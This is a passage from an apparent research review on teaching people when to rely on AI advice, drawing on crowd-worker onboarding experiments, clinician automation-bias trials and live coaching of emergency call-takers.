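This guarantee covers only a learner who behaves exactly as the model assumes. In a computer simulation of such a learner, four examples raised accuracy on an image-recognition task from 91% to 96%. Mozannar and colleagues added more support for human learners. The trainee answered each example or let the AI answer it, then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. Next, she saw two similar cases that called for opposite actions, along with ten words typical of that neighbourhood of examples. Finally, she wrote her own rule for when to use the AI and could consult it during the test.

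### What the first trainees learned

The researchers tried this on 150 American crowd workers, who answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and simulated an AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. A trainee who understood the examples would write a rule such as "the AI is good at politics". One group of 50 studied nine examples chosen by the new method, a second studied examples chosen by an older method, and a third had no teaching. Everyone then answered 15 questions, and the AI was right on seven of them.

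Teaching made almost no difference to overall scores, which averaged 58.2 out of 100 for the group taught by the new method and 57.6 for the untaught group. The taught group scored higher on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but lower on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8). Mozannar and colleagues concluded that people had learned when to answer for themselves, but not when to defer to the AI.

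The simulated AI scored either full marks or zero on each question, so the published averages are enough to estimate the four outcomes. The table shows these estimates per 100 questions. A person counts as following the AI only if they pressed the button that let it answer.

| | Untaught group | Taught group |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person used it | 28 | 28 |
| AI right, person answered herself | 18 | 19 |
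| AI wrong, person used it | 21 | 27 |
| AI wrong, person answered herself | 33 | 26 |

The taught group used the AI no more often than the untaught group when it was right, and more often when it was wrong. Teaching therefore seems to have made people worse at judging when to rely on the AI, but the comparison was unfair to the taught group. Only untaught participants could see the AI's answer and check it against the passage before deciding whether to use it. Mozannar and colleagues also suspect that some untaught participants pressed the button merely to save typing when the AI agreed with them. The experiment therefore compared being taught with seeing the AI's answer, but an operator in an emergency would normally see the answer whether or not they had been taught.

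The rules that trainees wrote help to explain the result. Only 25 of the 50 people taught by the new method wrote accurate rules, and the rest wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or irrelevant. With the older method, 14 of 50 wrote accurate rules. In the new-method group, people with accurate rules averaged 62.8 overall, and the others averaged 53.5. That gap may overstate the value of the rules, because the people who wrote accurate ones may already have been more careful readers. Even people with accurate rules often handed questions to the AI on topics where it was always wrong, so they were not acting on what they had learned.

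The researchers had also chosen the examples without knowing which questions the participants would find difficult, and their simulations suggest that this matters a lot. When the examples were chosen with full information about the simulated learner, her accuracy after training was about 6 percentage points below what she would reach by always making the best choice between her own answer and the AI's. When they were chosen without information about her mistakes, the gap was about 13 points, not much smaller than the 17 points with no teaching.

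### Finding weak spots and describing them

In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) addressed both problems. Before designing the lessons, they measured how people performed. They then gave trainees the rules instead of hoping trainees would work them out.

Their main task was to say whether a blurred photograph taken from a car contained a traffic light. Twenty-five people first did the task alone and then with an AI, which gave the researchers a record of who was right and when people chose to use the AI's answer. An existing model then turned each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for pictures with similar content. This let the researchers treat the photographs as points in a space and search it for regions where people would do better if they changed when they relied on the AI.

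Each region comes with an instruction, either to use the AI or to ignore it. The algorithm scores a region by its *gain*, the number of errors people make there now minus the number they would make if they followed the instruction. Suppose that among 100 photographs of motorways at night, people alone are right on 80 and the AI is right on 60. If people currently use the AI on a random half of them, they will be right on about 70. Teaching them to ignore it would raise this to 80, a gain of about 10. If they already ignore it on all of these photographs, the gain is zero and no lesson is needed, however bad the AI is. The method therefore looks for regions where people use the AI badly, which may not be the regions where the AI makes the most mistakes.

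The researchers also limited how large or small a region could be, and how many cases inside it could require the opposite action. The algorithm adds regions one at a time. If a case falls into several regions, the instruction shared by most of them applies. People carry on as before with cases outside every region.

At this stage a region is only a set of numbers, which a trainee can't use. To describe it, the algorithm prompts a large language model with captions of 15 pictures from inside the region and five from outside, and has it write a description that separates them. The algorithm then finds the outside picture that fits the description best and the inside picture that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and prompts the model again. One early description covered a motorway at night in various kinds of weather but left out that the road was empty, because captions don't mention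 the absence of cars. After the algorithm added a picture of a busy city street at night, the new description included the lack of traffic. MIT News simplifies the resulting rule to "ignore AI when it is a highway during the night."

Trainees then had a lesson on each region. In each lesson, they judged one photograph with the AI's answer in view, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read the rule. They could also browse other photographs from the region and see how people and the AI performed on them. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

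### Road images and multiple-choice questions

Mozannar and colleagues tested the training on this task and on multiple-choice questions from various academic subjects. For the questions, the AI was GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The participants were again crowd workers, about 50 per group. They judged 20 photographs or answered 15 questions in each condition. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

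| | Road images | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Practice and feedback, no rules | 80.4 | Not tested |
| Full lessons with rules | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| Rules shown during the test, no lessons | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| Full lessons, and rules shown during the test | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the road images, the full lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 percentage points. Trained participants also took about 6 seconds per photograph instead of 8. The researchers did not report results separately for right and wrong AI answers, so the source of the accuracy gain is unclear. With an AI that is right 79% of the time, it could have come from following about 7 more of every 100 right answers or overriding about 26 more of every 100 wrong ones.

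Some evidence suggests that the lessons did more than make people defer to the AI. Trained participants pressed the button to use the AI's answer on 25.5% of photographs, up from 16.5%. A person who accepted every answer would score 79%, so someone who started at 77.2% and accepted more answers at random would score between 77.2% and 79%. The trained group scored higher, which suggests that they had become more selective about which answers to accept. The evidence is not strong, because their lead over the AI alone was 3.6 points with a standard error of about 1.5.

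The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and it gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. Some explanations said that the question lacked necessary information, which warned people not to trust the answer. The researchers also point out that people who had no lessons still received a fact sheet about the AI and already did slightly better than the AI alone.

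This account is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The two tasks differ in many ways besides the gap in ability and the written explanations. The review by Raees and Papangelis also gives some reason for doubt, since it lists showing the AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though a statement that the question makes no sense may be easier to act on than a confidence score. Researchers could test the account by hiding the written explanations from half the participants and checking whether the lessons helped that half.

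### General lessons, warnings and feedback

Organisations often begin with general lessons about AI because these lessons need no local data and suit everyone. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) studied such lessons with members of the public. A lesson might explain that a model learns from past examples and can fail on unfamiliar ones. That could make a trainee more cautious, but to be cautious about the right cases, she must be able to recognise which ones are unfamiliar to the model.

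An accuracy figure has the same limitation, and its effect may not last. Mozannar and colleagues cite an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which telling people a model's accuracy affected how much they trusted it, but the effect faded quickly once they had watched the model work.

The fact sheet in the 2023 study was more specific. It listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% on those with one to four, and 86% on those with none. But a participant trying to decide whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light doesn't know how many it contains. She would have to work out that the AI often misses lights when there are only a few, so an answer of "no light" is worth checking. Other figures were easier to use, such as 83% accuracy when there were no cars. All participants received the fact sheet, so we can't tell from the study whether it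 helped.

Warnings about particular cases are more promising in principle, because they identify when the operator should be careful. But showing people the rules during the test, without lessons, produced no significant gain on the road images. On the multiple-choice questions, accuracy fell by about 5 points and people took 6 seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues call the fall weakly significant, though the *p*-value was 0.10 after correction for multiple comparisons. One possible reason for these results is that a warning is itself an AI output that can be wrong, and people who have never practised with it have little basis for deciding when to follow it.

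The effect of the rules is harder to separate from the effect of practice with feedback. People in one group practised on road images and were told whether they and the AI had been right, but received no rules. They were 3.2 points more accurate than people with no lessons, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mozannar and colleagues take this as evidence that the gain from the full lessons did not come only from familiarity with the task. But people given the full lessons were only 2.2 points more accurate than the practice group, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.9. The two groups also practised on examples chosen by different methods. The rules may have added something to practice, but this comparison is too small to establish it.

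A tutorial can also improve people's scores without teaching them anything about when to rely on an AI. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, compared written guidelines, random examples and carefully selected examples as ways to teach people to spot deceptive text, using patterns a model had learned. In their first experiment, participants had no help from the model during the test, so the test measured whether they had learned to do the task themselves. Similar training might make a dispatcher better at recognising a cardiac arrest but no better at judging when the software is wrong about one.

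What people do at the moment of decision may matter as much as what they know about the system. Raees and Papangelis list two measures with positive effects that a trainer could turn into habits. These are getting a second opinion and *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think about a case before they can accept the advice, for example by giving their own answer first. The studies they reviewed mostly built these steps into the interface, so they don't show that people would keep doing them after a course without the interface requiring it.

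### Letting trainees experience failures

Reading that a system sometimes fails is different from relying on it and finding out that it was wrong. In experiments, Bahner and colleagues and Sauer and colleagues exposed trainees to automation failures. Chandrasekaran and colleagues used seven hand-picked examples to teach crowd workers about an AI system that answers questions about pictures. Mozannar and colleagues report that this training made people better at detecting the system's failures. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022) examined a more active form of exposure, in which people debug an AI system to prepare for relying on it.

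A trainee who learns to spot failures may also start rejecting right answers, because the system fails more often in training than it does at work. To give trainees enough experience of failure in an hour, an instructor has to include far more wrong outputs than they will meet on the job. Suppose that background noise is present in 60% of the calls that a system gets wrong and 20% of those it gets right. If a training set contains 50 calls of each kind, there will be noise in 30 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. A trainee will learn that the system is wrong three times out of four when there is noise, and that she should override it then.

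Now suppose that at work the system is wrong on only 5% of calls. In 1,000 calls, she will hear noise in 30 of the 50 that the system gets wrong and 190 of the 950 that it gets right. If she overrides the system every time she hears noise, she will catch 30 errors and reject 190 correct outputs. She also needs to know the failure rate at work and to practise on a set of cases with that failure rate. In that set, noise is a reason to check the output if there is time, but no longer a reason to override it.

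However, failures in training do not always make people more sceptical. The people in the 2021 experiment practised with an AI that was completely unreliable on some topics, yet those taught by the new method used it on 55% of test questions, compared with 49% for the untaught group. This result is hard to interpret because the two groups could see different things, but it is a reason to measure how trainees respond to right and wrong outputs after experiencing failures, rather than assume they have become warier.

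In the same experiment, the taught group's nine examples did not cover two of the 11 topics. When people in this group handed the AI a question on one of those two topics, they scored an average of 43, compared with 51 on the topics they had practised. There were too few such questions to rule out chance, but a lower score would be expected if people learn where a particular system is weak and do not become better at judging AI advice in general.

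### Practice where the right answer is disputed

All these experiments used questions with known correct answers, such as whether a photograph contains a traffic light. In many settings where organisations use AI, the AI predicts one thing while the operator has to decide another. Since 2016, staff on the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used an AI tool to help them decide which reports to prioritise. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) describes interviews at the agency which found that staff had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it effectively.

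Suppose such a tool predicts whether a child will later enter foster care, but the call-taker has to decide whether someone should visit the family this week. A child who never enters care may still have needed the visit, and may even have stayed at home because of it. Scoring the call-taker against whether the child entered care would therefore count some good decisions as mistakes.

Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023), in *Training Towards Critical Use*, proposed that training in such cases should instead aim for *critical use*, the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. In a randomised online experiment, they gave novices quick, low-stakes practice at screening reports of child maltreatment with an AI's help. The novices came to disagree with the AI in a pattern similar to experienced workers'. They explained their decisions using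 the written account of each case, which the AI had not seen.

This is encouraging, because the written account gave the novices evidence about each case that the AI did not have. But experienced workers can be wrong. If they are too suspicious of a certain kind of family, novices who learn to disagree with the AI in the same places will be too suspicious as well. ShadowBox has the same problem, because its score measures agreement with a panel. Kawakami and colleagues deliberately moved away from scoring each decision as right or wrong, so their result can't be sorted into the four outcomes. It shows that practice can bring novices' judgements closer to those of experienced workers, but not whether children would be safer as a result.

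### After the feedback stops

Participants in these studies had little at stake. In the road-image experiment, Mozannar and colleagues paid people $3 for 20 photographs, with a $2 bonus for some who did well. That may have been enough to keep them attentive, but no one was hurt if they missed a traffic light, and no one blamed them for overriding the AI.

Most of the participants were also novices, and it is hard to predict how experienced staff would differ. A paramedic or duty officer can check the AI's advice against more knowledge of her own, so she might benefit more from learning where it is weak. But she may already have learned this from using it, or have firm habits that a 20-minute exercise would not change. Raees and Papangelis note that half of the 22 studies they reviewed acknowledged the limitations of using laypeople or giving participants tasks unrelated to their expertise.

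Perhaps the biggest difference is that participants learned after each training case whether the AI was right, while an operator may wait weeks to find out, or never learn. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin ran three randomised experiments on what people do in that situation. They found that people's reliance on a model depended on how often it agreed with them when they were confident of their own answer.

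That is a reasonable guide when the person's confidence is justified. But if a dispatcher is sure that young callers with chest pain are only anxious, software that correctly flags some of them as cardiac cases will seem unreliable to her, and she may start to discount its alerts about other patients. A trainer could guard against this by sending operators the outcomes of their past cases, especially those where they were confident and disagreed with the AI.

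Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after training, so we don't know whether the lessons would have lasted a month. Raees and Papangelis found that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time. Even lessons that a trainee remembers may no longer apply if the supplier updates the software and changes where it fails. People may then need to follow the new model on photographs where they should have ignored the old one.

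When the AI is updated, the 2023 method's algorithm can find new regions and write new rules without an expert's help. However, it needs cases with known answers on which operators have made decisions both alone and with the AI. An emergency service could first collect these decisions in simulations of past events. After each major update, it would have to collect the decisions made with the AI again, because operators may respond differently to the new version.

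## Studies of clinicians judging AI advice on test cases

Unlike most people in the laboratory experiments, radiologists and physicians have years of professional knowledge to check the AI's advice against, so they should be better able to notice when it is wrong. Researchers test this by giving clinicians old scans or written cases with known diagnoses, along with AI advice that is wrong in some cases. Some of these studies compare clinicians with more and less medical experience, while others recruit clinicians who have taken a course in using AI. A doctor may have a great deal of medical training and no training in AI, so the effects of each need separate evidence.

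### Radiologists and a simulated AI

In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of how far wrong advice can mislead experts. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. They believed a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had simulated the product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

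The table shows the percentage of mammograms that readers rated correctly. The last column is the average of the two published rates, weighted by how many of the 40 test cases each rate covers.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | All 40 cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 | 62 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 | 64 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

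Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right. It helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced readers then gave the correct rating less than half the time. Accepting every suggestion would have given a score of 70%. The less experienced readers scored lower than that, and the most experienced scored about the same.

The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% is the difference between accuracy with right advice and accuracy with wrong advice, so it includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. If a very experienced reader would have rated 65% of cases correctly on her own, wrong suggestions lowered her accuracy by about 20 points and right ones raised it by about 17. BI-RADS also has several categories, so a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

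A smaller eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews did compare readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service each examined 60 cases both ways. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as reassurance, even though they had no explicit wrong recommendation to accept, so training cases should include missed findings as well as false alarms.

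People may also defer to advice for reasons that have little to do with AI. In another experiment described by Sánchez, the same incorrect advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If that result generalizes, a doctor could learn a lot about how AI fails and still defer to a confident recommendation when she is unsure.

### What medical training adds

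In this literature, "trained" can mean only that clinicians had completed their medical training. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word this way, and none of its participants had any formal education in AI. Twenty-one clinicians each read four real children's records and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For two of the four records, software underlined behaviours relevant to autism and suggested a diagnosis, which was sometimes wrong.

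When the software was right, clinicians still in training made the correct decision 69% of the time and fully trained clinicians 56%. When it was wrong, those still in training were correct 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. The percentages fit the 42 decisions made with the software only if the 0% is 0 out of 4 and the 67% is 4 out of 6, so the second comparison rests on just 10 decisions.

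All the wrong advice also came from two cases, both involving children. The fully trained clinicians did slightly better with wrong advice than with right advice, which suggests those two cases were easier for them. The study is therefore consistent with the mammography result but adds little support for it. Leroy and colleagues recommend pairing the software with AI literacy training, but they did not test whether it helps.

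### Physicians who had taken an AI course

A trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, comes closer to addressing that question. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The first two topics are mostly system-focused, and the third is closer to decision-focused training.

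The physicians had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

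Physicians who received only unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, while those who received some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second.

Those averages cover three cases with flawed advice and three without. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, physicians given flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases where it was flawed. They would then have often resisted the errors or never seen them, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on those who did read a flawed recommendation was presumably larger. Alternatively, some physicians may have spotted an error and then distrusted sound advice on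 the next case, so part of the loss would be due to underreliance. The group averages are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

These physicians were still susceptible to wrong advice after twenty hours of training. The training may have helped, but the researchers randomised the errors, not the training. As Sánchez points out, without an untrained group the trial can neither estimate the effect of the course nor show that it had none. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30.

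The related trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has the same problem. All 60 physicians had been trained, and 58 completed the study. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to GPT-4o alongside conventional resources, and the rest had only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% and the others 42.6%, with about the same time spent per case. This is good evidence that access to the model helped trained physicians. The paper says the result underscores the need for AI education, but the difference cannot be due to that education because both groups had received it.

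In an American trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, hardly better than the 74% of those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. The Pakistani physicians gained more from AI, but comparing the trials does not show that their course was the reason. They scored only about 43% without AI, so they had far more to gain, and the trials used different versions of the model.

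To measure a course's effect, researchers would have to randomise the course itself. Half the physicians could take it before the test and half afterwards, and all would receive the same mix of sound and flawed advice.

In the related trial, the model alone outscored the physicians who used it by 11.5 points, but the physicians did better in 31% of cases, according to the LUMS account of the study. Qazi said the AI seemed to have missed warning signs and contextual details in these cases. A trainer could use such cases to teach physicians what to look for before they accept a diagnosis, though the pattern may change with a newer model.

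### Prompts and warning lights

Asking clinicians to consider whether the AI is right takes almost no effort. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this with 20 physicians at a Japanese university. The physicians read 20 histories taken from real patients by AI Monshin, software that questions patients on a tablet and lists ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in half the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. For each case, ten of them also had to say whether they thought the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

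The prompted physicians got 41.5% of cases right, and the others 46%. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is a benefit of only about 4 percentage points.

The answers to the prompt help explain why it failed. When the list contained the diagnosis, physicians said so in 87 of 100 judgements, but when the diagnosis was missing, they noticed in only 36 of 100. A physician needs some idea of the right diagnosis to know that it is missing from a list of ten, and the prompt gave no new information about what it was. In the earthquake example, by contrast, the duty officer's call to the nursing home was useful because the nurse could see whether the walls had cracked.

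Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians diagnosed 54.5% of cases correctly when they had judged the AI's list correctly, and 20.8% when they had misjudged it. The association held after adjusting for how common the disease was and how typical the symptoms were, and the researchers report it as evidence that better calibration contributes to better diagnosis. But a physician who recognises the disease will usually judge the list and diagnose the case correctly, so the association does not show that improving physicians' judgement of the list would improve their diagnoses.

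In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark test, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers averaged ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

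The traffic light, unlike the benchmark figure, varies from case to case. It works as a second opinion, and physicians may lose the benefit as soon as it is switched off. Physicians saw the figure and the light together, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. The planted errors may also have made the light look better than it would in a hospital. Three other models have a good chance of catching an error that a researcher inserted into ChatGPT's answer, but they may make the same mistakes that ChatGPT makes by itself.

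### Feedback on performance

Laboratory participants usually learned after each practice case whether the AI had been right, and clinicians could receive the same kind of feedback. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians to accept or reject the AI's recommendation on each of 21 written cases, 11 of which included deliberately wrong advice. After every case, participants learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost 10 points.

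Even so, they accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). The researchers counted 50 unrecorded responses as rejections, so these figures slightly overstate how sceptical people were.

Participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. One explanation is that nurses do not normally make diagnoses alone, so they had little basis for overruling one. A course for nurses might do better to teach them whom to call when a recommendation looks doubtful.

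This study cannot show whether the feedback helped, because everyone received it. Trust fell by about half a point over the 21 cases, but only in one of the two sets. A better test would withhold feedback from half the participants, then compare how both groups handle a new set of cases.

Clinicians in practice need feedback more than participants in a test do, because they see one patient at a time. Sánchez describes an evaluation of a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals had installed. Across more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 88% of the system's alerts were false, and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. No doctor could have worked out either figure from her own shift, and the missed cases produced no alert for her to remember.

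A hospital could compile such figures and send them to each radiologist or physician, along with the outcomes of their recent cases. Sánchez suggests that hospitals monitor how often clinicians disagree with an AI and test how well they perform without it, but says the proposal still needs validation.

### From test cases to decisions under time pressure

Test cases are a good way to show that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, and a reasonable final exam for a course, because the researcher knows the right answers and can include as many wrong outputs as she needs.

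These studies are less useful for predicting how often clinicians will make the right decision at work. Between 30% and 52% of the advice was wrong in the mammography study, the Japanese study and Choudhury and colleagues' study, which is far more than most hospitals would tolerate. Participants in Choudhury and colleagues' study made the right choice about 66% of the time, much better than the 48% they would have achieved by accepting all the advice. If they accepted correct advice and rejected wrong advice at the same rates with an AI that was right 95% of the time, they would be correct in about 82% of cases, compared with 95% if they accepted everything. These rates would probably change in practice, because people who see an error only once a week may become less watchful or may have better reason to trust the advice.

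Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those a real system makes. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, avoided this problem by using a real model's mistakes. Their AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. The AI's output generally improved the accuracy of 94 student and qualified radiographers, but not when it was wrong. It also didn't help students on the X-rays that showed an abnormality. Participants' trust in the AI fell over the session even though nobody told them the correct answers.

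Little of this research directly studies time pressure. The Pakistani trials allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, enough to look something up. Choudhury and colleagues gave one group 45 seconds per case and the other no fixed limit, but the two groups also saw different cases, so the researchers did not attribute any difference to time. Researchers could separate the two effects simply by randomly assigning time limits to the same set of cases.

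Clinicians working from a written case also get the facts in order. In an emergency, they are still collecting facts when the AI's suggestion arrives, and the suggestion may affect what they ask next. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* came closer to these conditions by having an AI offer suggestions during spoken consultations, while physicians were still questioning the simulated patient. It too reported a sign of overreliance. Unlike the clinicians in the studies of AI advice in Kenyan clinics, those in such simulations know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong.

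Most trials also end before clinicians have settled into using a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use it. They separate the effect of receiving assistance for the first time from the *habituation effect*, the further change from having had it on every earlier decision. A physician might check every recommendation carefully in her first week and almost none by her third month, and a test on the last day of a course would record only her early behaviour.

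Wang and Baiocchi define the *skilling effect* as the change in how well people decide without an AI system after they have been using it. Sánchez reports an early sign that this effect can be harmful. In colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish endoscopy centres, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so other things may also have changed between them. But if the decline is real, doctors who use an AI every day may gradually lose some of the independent judgement they need to catch its mistakes.

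## How live coaching works and what trials of it show

A live coach is beside the operator during the real event, so he can see what she does with an AI output when a caller is waiting and nobody yet knows the answer, which a test on old cases can't show. He can also step in before a mistake does harm. Most trials of such coaching come from work without AI, mainly resuscitation and childbirth. In several of them, coaching changed what people did, sometimes by a lot. There is much less evidence that the change lasts or that patients benefit.

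### A coached event from briefing to debrief

Suppose a 911 centre has software that monitors calls and alerts the call-taker when it detects a likely cardiac arrest. A new call-taker is working a live shift while an experienced colleague coaches her through a second headset. A woman rings to say that her husband has collapsed but is still breathing. The man's heart has stopped, and his wife has mistaken his gasping for breathing, but the software gives no alert.

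The coaching began with a *briefing* of a few minutes before the call came in. The coach and the call-taker chose one thing to work on, checking the breathing of anyone who has collapsed, whatever the software shows. They also agreed that the call-taker makes the decisions on each call until the coach says "my call", and that the coach makes them from then on.

Some surgeons put such agreements in writing. *Evaluating the Role of Surgical Telementoring in the Acquisition of Surgical Skills* is the protocol for a trial in which a mentor guides a trainee through an operation by video link and headset. Both sign a contract beforehand accepting the educational setting. Because the mentor is elsewhere, a skilled surgeon in the room holds the camera and intervenes only in an unexpected emergency.

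During the call, the coach observes in silence for as long as he safely can, because if he speaks first he won't find out what the operator would have done. He notes what he would do himself, ideally before he looks at the software's output, and then what she checks and decides.

The coach's notes should separate what the call-taker did alone from what she did with help. Coaches in BetterBirth, a programme for birth attendants in India, recorded each practice as completed, completed after a prompt, or not completed (Delaney, Maji and colleagues, 2017, *Improving Adherence to Essential Birth Practices Using the WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist*). Suppose the software is wrong on 8 of the calls the coach watches, and the call-taker overrides it on 6, but needs a prompt for 4 of those. Her rate without help is 2 in 8 (25%), which is a better guide to what she will do alone than the 6 in 8 (75%)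 in the log.

If the operator is about to make a mistake, the coach *intervenes*, starting with the least help that could work. The two *debrief* soon afterwards, preferably with the recording. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes a trainee in Nashville who complained that a training simulator had failed to credit her for verifying a caller's address. The recording showed that she had asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without checking the spelling or the cross-streets. Under stress, she had believed that asking for the address was the same as verifying it. An operator could easily make the same mistake with an AI alert, believing she had checked it when she had only read it twice.

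A debrief straight after the call can cover what the operator checked, but often not whether she was right. The coach has to learn later what the ambulance crew found, and tell her.

Over the following weeks he *fades* his help. He can attend fewer shifts, wait longer before he speaks, or stop giving the more explicit prompts. He judges when she is ready for each step from the decisions in his notes that she made without prompting.

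### The ladder of interventions

Roberts (2006), in *Real-time Coaching in Virtual Worlds*, described a series of increasingly explicit prompts for automated coaches in military simulators, where trainees steered ships or told pilots where other aircraft were. The coach says nothing while a trainee performs well. If the trainee performs poorly, the coach points out a cue, then says what is wrong, and finally says exactly how to fix it. Roberts gave no results for this design, but a human coach can use the same prompts. The table applies them to the case of the collapsed husband.

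| Step | The coach says | The call-taker still has to |
|---|---|---|
| Point out a cue | "Listen to his breathing." | Recognise gasping and work out what it means |
| Say what is wrong | "No alert doesn't mean he's breathing normally." | Choose a way to check |
| Say what to do | "Ask her to say 'now' each time he takes a breath." | Ask, and interpret the answer |
| Take over | "My call." | Watch, and discuss it afterwards |

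She learns more from the lower steps because they leave more of the decision to her. Roberts also advises coaches to direct attention to cues that will still be there when the coaching stops. On her first night alone, she will still be able to hear a man gasping, but she won't have the coach's frown to guide her.

The coach needs the same ladder when an alert does appear and the call-taker is about to dismiss it because the caller sounds calm. He can ask "What has she told you about his breathing?" in both cases. If he speaks up only when the call-taker accepts an output, he will teach her to doubt the software in general. In a real event he seldom knows whether the output is right, but he can judge whether she made a check that could change her decision and whether she acted on the answer.

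Many errors can wait until the review. Roberts has the coach ask whether a point can wait, how long it will take to say and absorb, what else is happening, and whether the trainee will soon have a chance to use it. If the call-taker has entered a code that the dispatcher can correct later, the coach should write the error down and keep quiet.

The coach must take over when waiting longer risks serious, irreversible harm and no prompt is likely to work in the time left. He can find that moment by working backwards. Suppose the delay becomes dangerous in 60 seconds, taking over the call takes 15, and each prompt takes 15 to say and act on. He has time for three prompts, one for each step of the ladder. With only 30 seconds, he has time for one, so he should go straight to telling the operator what to do.

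Some coaches are not allowed to take over. BetterBirth's coaches were nurses, but they did not treat patients. In an emergency they could call the facility's medical officer. A centre that brings in a coach from outside also needs someone with the authority to step in whom the coach can call, and the coach has to allow for the time this takes.

### How call-takers and air controllers learn on the job

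Emergency call centres already do a lot of live coaching. Chen and Ma, who built their training simulator with Nashville's emergency communications department, report that preparing one new call-taker can take up to 720 hours of one-to-one instruction. That is 18 forty-hour weeks in which an experienced person is unavailable for normal duty, a heavy burden for the many centres where more than a quarter of posts are vacant.

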